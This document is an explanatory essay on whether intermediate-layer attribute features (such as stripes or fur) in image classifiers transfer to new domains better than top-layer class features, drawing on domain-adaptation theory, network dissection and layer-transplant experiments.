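# Do mid-level attribute features transfer across domains better than top-layer class features?

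## What attributes, layers and domains are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "elephant". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label in a series of steps called layers. The numbers a layer passes on are its features. Some features respond to a vertical edge or a patch of brown, others to fur or stripes, and others mostly to one animal. Classifiers tend to do worse on pictures that differ in kind from their training pictures, and a long-standing argument is that features for things like fur and stripes transfer to these pictures better than features for particular animals.

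Attributes are nameable visual properties, such as fur and stripes, that different classes can share. Gan, Yang and Gong (2016), in *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, give the example of "furry", which fits zebras, lions and mice. A single object also has several attributes (a car is boxy and has wheels), so grouping objects by attribute gives different groups than grouping them by class.

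*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a dataset for tests such as training a network on photographs and then showing it drawings. Its 9,991 images cover seven classes (dogs, elephants, giraffes, horses, guitars, houses and people), each shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

### How a network builds its features

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of many filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, and adds up the products. A high sum means that the spot resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer does the same to the resulting maps of sums, so its filters respond to patterns of patterns and cover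 a wider stretch of the photograph. Through the layers, the grid shrinks and the number of features at each position grows. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last block outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 features at each position.

A network learns its filters during training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over many labelled examples to reduce the classification error. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that the first layer nearly always learns edge filters and colour blobs when trained on natural images, whatever the dataset.

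For the layers above, *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic labelling method. It collects the images that activate a feature most strongly, then picks the best-matching word from 20,000 common English words. In ResNet-50, colour words dominated at the start of the network, words for textures and materials in the middle, and words for objects towards the end. The labels are rough, as an earlier user study found that 55 to 80 per cent of the method's descriptions fitted. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the features with above-average match scores.

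A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in a common model size). These lists then pass through a stack of blocks, often twelve. Each block has an attention step, which updates every patch with a weighted mix of information from all the other patches, and a feedforward step, which processes each patch by itself. The block adds its results to its input instead of replacing it, so early information can reach much later blocks.

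Attention in a vision transformer spans the whole image from the first block, so the design doesn't force simple features to come before complex ones, but they mostly do. Dorszewski and colleagues examined four vision transformers and found colours first (in one model, 19 features of the first layer were labelled "green"), textures in the early and middle layers, and objects and animals in the late layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers 6,600 features from every layer of three models, and its human annotators found a similar order, with colours and lines early and object parts and whole objects later. One feature about halfway through the layers responds to the foreheads of various animals, even when the animals look very different.

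### The last feature layer, and ways of reusing a network

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits a network into a featurizer, which turns the image into features, and a classifier, which turns features into a label. The last feature layer, also called the penultimate or top layer, feeds its output to the classifier. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

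A weighted sum can only separate horses from elephants if their features are already linearly separable. Alain and Bengio (2016) explain in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training therefore pushes directly on the last feature layer to separate the classes, while any separation in lower layers arises as a by-product. Features shaped by this pressure are class-discriminative, meaning they distinguish the training classes from one another.

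Freezing a trained network means leaving all its weights unchanged and using it to turn images into features. Fine-tuning means continuing to train it on new data, which changes some or all of the weights. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers to recognise eight types of blood cell, the share of features with colour and texture labels rose and the share with animal and object labels fell.

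Linear probing is mainly used to measure how well a linear classifier can predict labels from a layer's output. The researcher freezes the network and trains a new classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), on the output *h* of one layer, adjusting only the weights *W* and the offsets *b*. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the method, trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. The probes' error fell at almost every step through the network, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last.

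Deeper layers make it easier for a linear classifier to tell a horse from an elephant, although the information needed to do so is already in the pixels and no layer can add to it. A probe's score holds only for the labels and images used to measure it. Alain and Bengio probed for the network's own training classes on the same kind of photograph, so their curve doesn't show what happens with drawings. A probe can also be fitted to other labels, such as "striped" or "photograph or drawing".

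"The output of a layer" can refer to more than one place in a model, so two studies of "the last layer" may have measured different things. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) identify eight places in each transformer block where a probe can be attached. Across 270 pairings of a vision model with a dataset, the most accurate probe was at one particular place inside the feedforward step in 64.8 per cent of cases, and at the block's final output, where most researchers probe, in only 5.9 per cent.

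### Two meanings of "mid-level"

Researchers use "mid-level" to describe either a feature's content or its position in a network. Gan and colleagues use the first sense when they place attributes between low-level cues such as edges and high-level labels such as "elephant". This doesn't specify where in a network the attributes appear. In the second sense, mid-level features are those in an intermediate layer, which is any layer between the first and the last feature layer, whatever its features respond to.

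Papers often conflate a feature's depth in the network with what it represents. *Revisiting Mid-Level Patterns for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Recognition* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines mid-level features in a footnote by depth alone, as those from every layer except the first and the last. But it explains why they should transfer by their content, since a circle, a dot or a zebra's stripe can recur in a medical image, while wings and limbs cannot. Its measurements compare blocks of a network. A finding that the third block transfers better would show that stripes transfer better only if there were also evidence that the third block is where stripes are represented.

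On present evidence, the two meanings coincide only loosely. Colour is an attribute by any definition, yet Dorszewski and colleagues found it concentrated in the first layer of vision transformers and almost gone by the last. Textures peak in the early and middle layers but never disappear. *LSA-PAST* (2026), drawing on earlier studies of vision transformers, places colour and texture in roughly the first four layers and the assembly of parts into shapes in the next four. The middle layers also contain many features that are not attributes in the ordinary sense. The annotators in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found middle-layer features the hardest to name; some of these features responded to the gap between two objects, or to vanishing points.

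*Vertical Fusion* (2026) reports that the hierarchy is pronounced in convolutional networks, while vision transformers are more uniform from bottom to top. The top layers also contain some information about attributes. Most of the attribute detectors that Gan and colleagues surveyed used features made for recognising objects, and these detectors worked to a degree, although Gan and colleagues think such features are a poor choice.

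In the animal network, "brown" is probably easiest to find near the bottom, "striped" somewhat higher and "four-legged" higher still, but a probe on the last feature layer may well recover all three. So a finding about intermediate layers does not by itself establish anything about attributes, or vice versa.

### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer" is just as slippery. Mancini, Akata and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Recognizing Unseen Categories in Unseen Domains*, separate the cases by whether the classes change, the domain changes, or both. A domain, for now, is a source of images with its own look, such as photographs or drawings. For a network that has trained on photographs of horses and elephants, the tests are these:

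| What changes | Test images | Usual name for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Domain only | Drawings of horses and elephants | Domain generalisation or domain adaptation |
| Classes only | Photographs of dogs and giraffes | Zero-shot or few-shot learning |
| Both | Drawings of dogs and giraffes | Cross-domain few-shot learning, among others |

When only the domain changes, the labels stay the same, so the old classifier can be used without retraining. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which tests this with 50 black-and-white sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Domain generalisation uses no data from the new domain during training, while domain adaptation uses some images from it, often without labels. The task in *SketchTransfer* (2019), for instance, supplies labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches.

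When the classes change, the old classifier has no output for a new class such as "giraffe". Recognising it requires either a few labelled examples (few-shot learning) or a description, such as a list of attributes (zero-shot learning). Attributes are useful here because "four-legged" and "spotted" can describe an animal that was missing from the training set. But Mancini and colleagues note that success on new classes does not guarantee success in a new domain. A detector for "spotted" that works on photographs of unfamiliar animals may still fail on a pencil drawing.

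Gan and colleagues describe their work as domain generalisation, but they treat each class as a domain. They ask whether a "four-legged" detector trained on horses, cows, zebras and pigs also works on a giant panda. In the table above, this is a change of classes only. Zou and colleagues use pencil drawings of new classes, so both the classes and the style change. The two results should therefore not be treated as evidence on the same question.

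### Domain shift, dataset bias and spurious cues

Formally, a domain is a probability distribution over images, which sets how often each one appears. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave this definition in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the training images and that of the images the model is later given. Going from photographs to line drawings is a large shift, because colour and fur mostly disappear while outlines remain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention less visible shifts, such as a change of hospital for a medical system or of weather for a self-driving car.

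Dataset bias is a narrower term for regularities that come from how people collected or processed a dataset, not from the visual world it is meant to represent. For example, one collection of horse photographs might come from a sales catalogue, with every animal side-on and centred, and another from webcams. Both show real horses, but a model trained on the first may do poorly on the second. Biases of this kind separate the four photo collections in VLCS, a benchmark older than PACS. When Li and colleagues ran both benchmarks through a standard network, the styles in PACS were much further apart than the collections in VLCS. Dataset bias can therefore produce domain shift, but in this comparison it produced much less than a change from photographs to drawings.

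A spurious cue predicts the class in the training data but not in general. If most of the horses stand on grass and most of the elephants on dry earth, a network can score well by responding to green. That cue is missing when a horse is drawn on white paper. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list object backgrounds and texture statistics among the spurious cues that models commonly learn. An attribute can itself be spurious. "Grassy" is an attribute, since it is nameable and many classes share it, but it describes the background. So does "bush", an example from Gan and colleagues that appears in pictures of elephants, sheep and giraffes.

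### Measuring the distance between domains

The Proxy A-distance puts a number on how different two domains are. Ben-David and colleagues proposed it, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out the usual recipe. Pool images from both domains, label each one by where it came from, train a classifier on part of the pool to tell the two apart, and measure its error *e* on the rest. The distance is

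*d* = 2(1 − 2*e*).

Let *p* be the share of drawings that the classifier labels "drawing", and *q* the share of photographs that it wrongly labels "drawing". If there are equal numbers of drawings and photographs, the classifier's error is *e* = ½[(1 − *p*) + *q*]. Then 1 − 2*e* = *p* − *q*, so the distance, 2(1 − 2*e*), equals 2(*p* − *q*).

If *e* = 0.5, the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and *d* = 2(1 − 1) = 0. If *e* = 0.25, it might label 75 per cent of the drawings and 25 per cent of the photographs as drawings; the gap is 0.5 and *d* = 1. If *e* = 0, it makes no mistakes and *d* = 2, the maximum.

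One can run the recipe on the features of any layer, so the same photographs and drawings may be far apart at one layer and close together at another. The result also depends on the choice of classifier. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) raises the limitation that there is no agreed point at which two domains stop being similar.

Zou and colleagues measured distances from the training classes of miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The distance was 0.60 for bird photographs, 1.80 for pencil drawings (an error of 5 per cent) and 2.00 for images of malaria cells. For miniImageNet's own test classes, which are photographs from the same source, it was 0.53 rather than 0. Horses and sofas look different even in pictures from the same source, so the measure reflects a change of classes as well as a change of domain.

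A small distance between domains does not guarantee good transfer. A layer that output the same numbers for every image would have a distance of 0 but be useless. Ben-David and colleagues proved that error in the new domain is at most the sum of the error in the old domain, the distance between the domains, the error of the best single classifier for both, and terms that shrink as the samples grow. Features therefore have to keep error in the old domain low as well as the distance.

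Their own test used a program that labelled parts of speech and moved it from financial news to biomedical abstracts. Compressing the original features at random cut the distance between the domains from 1.80 to 0.22, but the error in the new domain rose from 25 to 56 per cent. A compression built around features common to both kinds of text cut the distance to 0.21, with an error of 22 per cent.

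## The argument for attribute-like features and what it assumes

The argument began with the problem of recognising classes that a system had never seen. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) pointed out that a classifier trained on horses and people cannot sensibly label a centaur. They proposed training computers to describe objects as well as name them. A system could then recognise a goat from a description (four legs, a face, horns and fur) without training on pictures of goats.

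Their list had 64 attributes, covering parts ("has wheel"), shapes ("is cylindrical") and materials ("is furry"). Online workers marked which attributes applied to each of about 12,000 objects from 20 everyday classes, and to objects from 12 further classes such as wolf, centaur and carriage. The system used no neural network. It measured colours, textures, edges and local patterns inside a box around the object, ran one detector per attribute on these measurements, and chose the class whose written description best matched the detectors' output. On the 12 new classes it was right 32.5 per cent of the time, about as often as a classifier that used no attributes and was trained on eight pictures of each class.

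In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) built a similar system for 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. They argued that properties like shape and colour do not belong to any one recognition task, so a researcher can train the detectors in advance, even on an unrelated set of images. The detectors must then handle a new dataset as well as new classes. Farhadi and colleagues also discussed changes of dataset in their closing remarks. Most object detectors of the time worked well only when the training and test sets were very similar, and they suspected that these detectors had learned the biases of their datasets along with the objects.

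Other researchers then applied the idea to domains. Gan and colleagues did so by analogy, treating each class as a domain. Lin, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Mid-level Feature Alignment Network for Unsupervised Cross-Dataset Person Re-Identification*, assumed that two collections of street-camera images share attributes such as red backpacks even though they show different people. Kang and Nandakumar (2021), in *Discovering Spatial Relationships by Transformers for Domain Generalization*, made the related argument that in PACS the arrangement of an object's parts, such as the two wheels of a car seen from the side, should stay the same when the style changes.

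Both of these last two papers take their features from the last convolutional layer, and neither favours intermediate layers. The claim about depth comes from work like that of Zou and colleagues, who reasoned that the middle of a network should transfer because of what mid-level patterns contain.

### The premises

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows:

1. Different classes share attributes, so an attribute detector stays useful when the classes or the kind of picture change.
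2. Class-discriminative features absorb cues that are specific to the training dataset, because training rewards any cue that separates the classes.
3. Intermediate layers hold the attributes, while the last feature layer holds class-discriminative features.
4. Therefore, features from intermediate layers transfer better to new domains.

The first premise combines the claim that classes share attributes with the claim that an attribute detector still works on a new kind of picture. The first claim is true by definition, but the second does not follow from it.

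The second premise is plausible, but it applies to attribute detectors too. Farhadi and colleagues give the example of a "wheel" detector trained on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes. Nearly every wheel in such a dataset has metal around it, so the detector can score well by responding to metal. The labels "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in their main dataset, but 0.17 in the twelve new classes, which include wooden carriages. When they trained the two detectors in the ordinary way and ran them on the new classes, the outputs still had a correlation of 0.56.

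Farhadi and colleagues tried to fix this by selecting, within each class, measurements that distinguish objects with visible wheels from those without. They pooled these measurements and trained the wheel detector on them alone. Cars with and without visible wheels are both metallic, so measurements that distinguish them are more likely to concern wheels. The correlation between the outputs fell to 0.28, which is closer to the true value but still too high. Training on attribute labels therefore does not by itself keep out dataset-specific cues.

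Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with two further assumptions. Intermediate layers would have to contain fewer of the dataset-specific cues than the last feature layer, or at least make them easier to ignore. They would also have to contain enough information to tell the classes apart.

### Two links that have to hold

To recognise an animal by its attributes, a model first detects the attributes in an image and then infers the class from them. For this method to transfer to a new domain, the detectors must respond to the same properties in the new images, and those properties must be associated with the same classes as before.

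The link between an attribute and a class can be stable across domains, as it is for stripes and zebras in photographs and cartoons, but still too weak to identify the class. When Farhadi and colleagues gave a simple classifier the true attribute labels, which ruled out detector errors, it was only 74 per cent accurate on the 20 classes. Cats and dogs, for instance, can share every attribute on the list. To compensate, Farhadi and colleagues added 1,000 artificial attributes, each defined by a random split, such as cats on one side and dogs on the other, which makes them class-discriminative features.

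The link from pixels to attribute depends on the attribute and on how the images change. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested it for colour, using linear probes at every layer of five frozen vision models. The probes had to predict an object's typical colour for classes absent from the probes' own training data. Removing the visible colour from the images made the colour probes do worse, while probes for the object's class continued to work. In this test the class was more stable than the attribute, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument.

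Results for shape are more encouraging. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on natural images to distinguish objects from their backgrounds, then tested them on images with randomised textures. For several vision transformers, accuracy did not fall. It fell substantially for most of the models trained to recognise objects, although their probes still did better than a guess based on position alone. These models had more trouble with altered colours than with altered textures. Separating an object from its background is simpler than detecting "four-legged", but a detector for leg shape would probably benefit from the same stability.

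### A worked example with zebras and horses

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish zebras from horses, which are equally common. It has two cues, a stripe detector and the presence of grass, which are independent within each class. The stripe detector fires on 90 per cent of zebras and 10 per cent of horses. In the training photographs, grass appears behind 95 per cent of zebras and 5 per cent of horses.

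The best way to combine the cues is to weight each by its log-odds, the logarithm of how much more often it occurs with zebras than with horses. Grass gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and stripes get ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The classifier adds a cue's weight when the cue is present, subtracts it when the cue is absent, and predicts "zebra" if the total is positive. Because grass has the larger weight, it determines the prediction whenever the cues conflict. A striped animal without grass scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier labels it a horse, and an unstriped animal on grass scores +0.74, so the classifier labels it a zebra.

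Following the grass does no harm in the training photographs. It is right 95 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for stripes alone, so training does not favour stripes. The argument for attribute-like features is most convincing when the backgrounds change. Suppose grass appears behind 30 per cent of zebras and 70 per cent of horses in new photographs. The classifier that uses both cues is then right only 30 per cent of the time, while stripes alone are still right 90 per cent of the time.

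Drawings break the other link. Suppose artists use hatching for shade and often leave out a zebra's stripes, so the stripe detector fires on half of the zebras and half of the horses and therefore carries no information about the class. If the drawings are on white paper, the classifier that uses both stripes and grass does no better, because it calls every animal a horse when there is no grass.

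| Test images | Accuracy with grass and stripes | Accuracy with stripes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 95% | 90% |
| New photographs | 30% | 90% |
| Drawings on white paper | 50% | 50% |

The example also exposes a problem with the third premise. If intermediate layers hold colours and textures, they hold the evidence for grass, which is green and made of thin blades, as well as for stripes. Grass is a poor cue because it belongs to the background, regardless of which layer represents it, so choosing a lower layer would not separate it from stripes.

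"Absorb", in the second premise, can also mean two things. The network may keep stripes and grass as separate features and merely give grass too much weight. Then retraining the classifier on labelled examples from the new photographs restores 90 per cent accuracy. Or the network may have merged the cues into a single "zebra" feature that records only their total. That feature takes the values 5.14 (both cues), 0.74 (grass only), −0.74 (stripes only) and −5.14 (neither). Striped and unstriped animals alternate along this scale, so no single cut-off separates them. A retrained linear classifier can reach at most 70 per cent accuracy, by reversing the old rule. Only this kind of merging gives a strong reason to look below the last feature layer.

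### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, refined their earlier bound on the error in a new domain. For a two-class classifier *h* trained in a source domain S and used in a target domain T, the new bound is

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *C* + λ.

- εₜ(*h*) is the error in the target domain, and εₛ(*h*) is the error in the source domain.
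- *d* is the distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers of the kind in use and find how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The distance is twice the largest gap that any such pair produces. Measuring it requires images from both domains but no labels.
- *C* allows for measuring the distance on a finite sample. With *m* images from each domain, it equals 4√[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ))/*m*], where *v* measures how flexible the classifiers are (their VC dimension) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
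- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this kind can reach.

The proof compares *h* with the classifier *h*\* that achieves this lowest total. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most ½*d* higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds shows that the target error of *h* is at most εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ. Estimating the distance from a sample introduces *C*.

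The zebra example shows what each term does. With unlimited images, *C* vanishes and the other terms are:

| Features and target images | εₛ | ½*d* | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and stripes, new photographs | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Stripes alone, new photographs | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stripes alone, drawings | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

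The distance in the first row arises because grass and stripes conflict in 14 per cent of the training photographs but in 66 per cent of the new ones, a gap of 0.52. Dropping the grass removes this distance and raises the source error only slightly, so it is well worth doing.

In the drawings, the distance for stripes alone is also zero. The detector fires on half of all images in both domains, so its output can't distinguish photographs from drawings. Yet it classifies the drawings no better than chance. This failure appears only in λ, which can't be calculated without labels from the target domain, so the feature would look stable to a researcher who had only unlabelled drawings.

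Features can therefore differ less between domains and still classify worse, for either of two reasons. The relation between feature and class can break down in the target domain, as it does in the drawings, and this raises λ. The features can also lose information about the classes in every domain, which raises εₛ. This happened in the 2006 experiment with randomly compressed text features, where the loss on the labelled training text rose from 0.003 to 0.254.

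The same trade-off applies to the choice of layer. In Alain and Bengio's probes of ResNet-50, the error on the training classes was much higher at the bottom of the network than at the top, so an intermediate layer usually has a larger εₛ than the top layer. Its bound is lower only if ½*d* and λ together fall by more than εₛ rises. Even then, the intermediate layer may do worse in practice, because the bound only limits how large the error can be.

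### Which layers hold the attributes

The third premise is empirical, and the classic evidence for it comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) in *Network Dissection*. They used images annotated with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts and objects, most of them outlined in the image. For every unit (the output of one filter), they kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of its responses and marked where in the images these occurred. They then divided the area where the marked regions overlapped a concept's outlined regions by the total area the two covered. If the result was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept.

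In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, colours and textures dominated the first two of the five convolutional layers, while detectors for objects and parts emerged mainly in the fifth. This supports the familiar order from simple to complex but fits the premise poorly, because parts such as legs and wheels are attributes too, and they appeared alongside whole objects near the top of the network. The fifth convolutional layer was not the last feature layer, however, as AlexNet has further layers above it. The labels for the lower layers are also less reliable. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in the fifth layer but only 37 per cent in the first.

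The features a network learns depend on its training task as well as on depth. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, since its inputs contained no colour. Networks trained without human labels tended to develop many texture detectors and few object detectors, even in the last convolutional layer. Dorszewski and colleagues saw a similar effect in a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. Almost half of its labelled neurons in the middle layers had texture or material labels, more than in the other models.

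A further experiment by Bau and colleagues limits what such labels can establish. They rotated the 256 features of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, replacing each with a random mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent, but the layer still contained exactly the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same output as before. A layer can thus fully represent an attribute without having a single unit that stands for it. Counting "striped" units measures how the layer organises its information, whereas the argument about transfer depends on what a classifier can read from the layer.

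Dorszewski and colleagues found that colour-labelled neurons had almost disappeared by the last layer in vision transformers including CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) examined the match between image and text, which CLIP computes from its final output. It used heat maps of artificial scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders to show which parts of the image contributed to the match with a word. The results were best for colour, followed by shape and material, and worst for size and location. So CLIP's final output carries information about colour, even though few neurons in the last layer are labelled with it. However, captions often mention colours, so a network trained only to name animals may keep less of this information.

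*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also looked for attributes in CLIP's final image output, using 20,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. It compared the trained models with random controls, which is useful because a probe that can choose from hundreds of features can have some success even when training has contributed nothing. The trained models did better than the controls on the study's measure of how closely features and attributes correspond, with each of three ways of scaling the features.

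Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, are a plausible mechanism for this persistence. Dorszewski and colleagues cite earlier work on convolutional networks in which simple concepts travelled along these connections and stayed available throughout the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that information about where things are in the image also remained available at every depth, although it became more diffuse.

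The same study gives a reason to doubt that lower features are always more stable. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners only when the corner lines up with the transformer's grid of patches, and not when it falls across several patches. Shifting a drawing by a few pixels could therefore switch this feature off, while the forehead feature halfway through the network responds across very different animals. This favours mid-level features over first-layer ones, but it is not evidence that they are more stable than top-layer features.

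The third premise is therefore too simple, since some attributes remain readable at the end of the network. Intermediate layers may still transfer better, but the reason would have to be that class-specific cues in the last feature layer outweigh the attributes or merge with them, as in the single "zebra" feature. The labels on individual units cannot show whether this happens.

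## Experiments that transplant or retrain layers

Researchers have tested how useful a layer is for a new task by copying layers from one network into another, or by retraining part of a network and leaving the rest unchanged. Yosinski and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2014, and later papers regularly cite it for the claim that features go from general in early layers to specific in later ones.

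### Copying layers into a new network

Yosinski and colleagues defined the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which a network can use them for another task B. They created the two tasks by randomly splitting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, each with about 645,000 images. They trained an eight-layer AlexNet-style network on each set. Layer 7 is the last feature layer, and layer 8 is the classifier.

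The transplant has four steps:

1. Copy the first *n* layers of the network trained on A, for some *n* from 1 to 7.
2. Freeze these layers.
3. Put new layers with random weights on top, to make eight in all, and train only the new layers on B.
4. Compare the result with the network that trained on B from the start.

If the accuracy is the same for *n* = 3, the third-layer features from A work as well for B as features learned from B itself.

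There was also a control, in which the frozen layers came from B's own network. These features already suit the task, so any loss in the control must come from cutting the network in two and retraining the upper part. The total loss therefore splits into two parts:

loss = (original − control) + (control − transplant).

For example, if the original network scored 62 per cent, the control 59 and the transplant 57, 3 points of the loss would come from the cut and 2 from features that suit A better than B.

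The original networks were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Over four random splits of the classes, the pattern was as follows:

| Layers copied | Loss in the control | Loss in the transplant | Main cause of the transplant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | Almost none | – |
| 3 | Some | Slight | Broken co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest | Clear | Broken co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Little | Clear | Specialisation |

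Co-adaptation means that features in neighbouring layers come to depend on each other during joint training. A fourth-layer feature may be of little use alone but work well with a particular set of fifth-layer weights. When the fourth layer is frozen and the fifth starts again from random weights, training often fails to find that set again, even though the original network had it. So the control performs worse in the middle of the network because training fails, not because the middle features contain too little information. Without the control, the middle layers would have looked more specialised than they are.

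At layers 6 and 7, where there is little left to relearn, the control's performance almost recovers, but the transplant's does not. This is evidence that these layers have specialised in the classes of A.

The loss from transferring frozen layers depends on how similar the two sets of classes are. With all seven feature layers frozen, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points when the classes were split at random. A random split puts similar classes in both halves. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, from tabby to cheetah, so each half gets six or seven of them, and a cat detector learned on one half remains useful on the other. Yosinski and colleagues then made the halves as different as they could, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other, and the loss rose to 25 points.

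The upper features may have become too specific to their classes, which would explain this larger loss and fit the argument for attribute-like features. But attribute detectors would also be less useful across this split, because fur and legs are common among the natural classes and rare among the man-made ones.

When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep training on B instead of freezing them, the losses disappeared and the networks outperformed those trained on B alone by an average of 1.6 points. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the control trained for just as long and did not improve in the same way. The gain was slightly larger, at 2.1 points, when they copied at least five layers. So although the upper layers transfer worst when frozen, they are still a good starting point for further training.

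Even poorly matched features worked better than random filters. With random filters in the first one or two layers, accuracy fell quickly, and with three or more random layers it was close to chance. Some of the drop may be due to the training settings, since the network with three random layers failed to converge.

### What the transplant leaves open

Both halves of the data come from ImageNet, so the classes change but the dataset does not. If ImageNet's photographers tended to centre their subjects, a feature that relied on centring would work equally well in both halves and would count as general. The same feature might fail on another collection of photographs, and would be even more likely to fail on sketches.

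The experiment also changes how many new layers are trained, so it doesn't compare a classifier on a middle layer with a classifier on the last feature layer. For *n* = 3, five new layers learn from hundreds of thousands of labelled images. For *n* = 7, only the classifier is new, which makes the network a linear probe of layer 7 on new classes. Keeping fewer layers leaves more of the network free to learn what B requires, which helps with this much data but would help less with ten images per class. The curve therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by keeping more layers. Keeping the first layer loses none, yet Alain and Bengio's probes showed that a linear classifier can do little with such early features.

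Yosinski and colleagues did not measure attributes, but we can make a rough guess by combining their results with those of Bau and colleagues, who found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers of AlexNet, and parts and objects in the fifth. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The fifth transferred less well, but mainly because of broken co-adaptation. This is weak evidence that attribute features transfer well. However, a transplant moves the fifth layer's part and object detectors together, so we can't tell which of them accounted for the performance.

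### Transplants to other kinds of image

A later method, stitching, avoids relearning the upper layers. It joins the lower part of one trained network to the upper part of another and trains only a simple connecting layer between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) judges the lower part by the loss of the joined network. It also points out a weakness of linear probes, which nearly always score an early layer below a later one, even if the early layer comes from a better network. This happens because a probe lacks the further processing that early features need, which the upper layers of a stitched network provide.

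*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. Networks trained on the same dataset could be joined almost perfectly. The ImageNet and CelebA networks also worked well together, especially when joined at the lower layers. So the generality of lower layers is not just a result of drawing both tasks from ImageNet, although both datasets consist of photographs.

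Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, applied the transplant to a harder case, synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected radio waves. They froze the first *k* layers of a network trained on other data, which included ordinary photographs, and trained the rest to recognise targets such as ships. They called layer *k* general if the result beat a network trained on the radar images alone. They concluded that the usual findings from photographs only partly hold for radar. However, their criterion for generality does not separate specialisation from broken co-adaptation, so a poor score for a middle layer could result from either.

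Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, transferred networks trained on ImageNet to five medical datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. They copied the ImageNet weights up to a chosen block and filled the remaining blocks with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. This tests whether the learned features matter or whether weights of a suitable size are enough. They then trained all the layers on the medical images, so the experiment tests the copied weights as a starting point, not as frozen features.

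The answer depended on the type of network. In DeiT, a plain vision transformer, most of the benefit came from the early blocks. DeiT reached a recall of 0.82 on the skin lesions with all of its ImageNet weights, and 0.61 with random weights of the right size. Transferring only the first five of its twelve blocks worked about as well as transferring the whole network. In convolutional networks, all layers contributed evenly to the benefit when the medical dataset was small, but the benefit nearly disappeared when the dataset was large. ResNet-50 gained 0.16 in recall on the 25,000 skin images, but on 224,000 chest X-rays its score rose only from 0.794 to 0.800 (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

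For DeiT, this seems to support the lower and middle layers, but only in the sense that the later blocks added little on these datasets. It doesn't show that the later blocks' features do harm. No particular depth stood out for the convolutional networks, which the idea of a hierarchy from edges to objects fits best.

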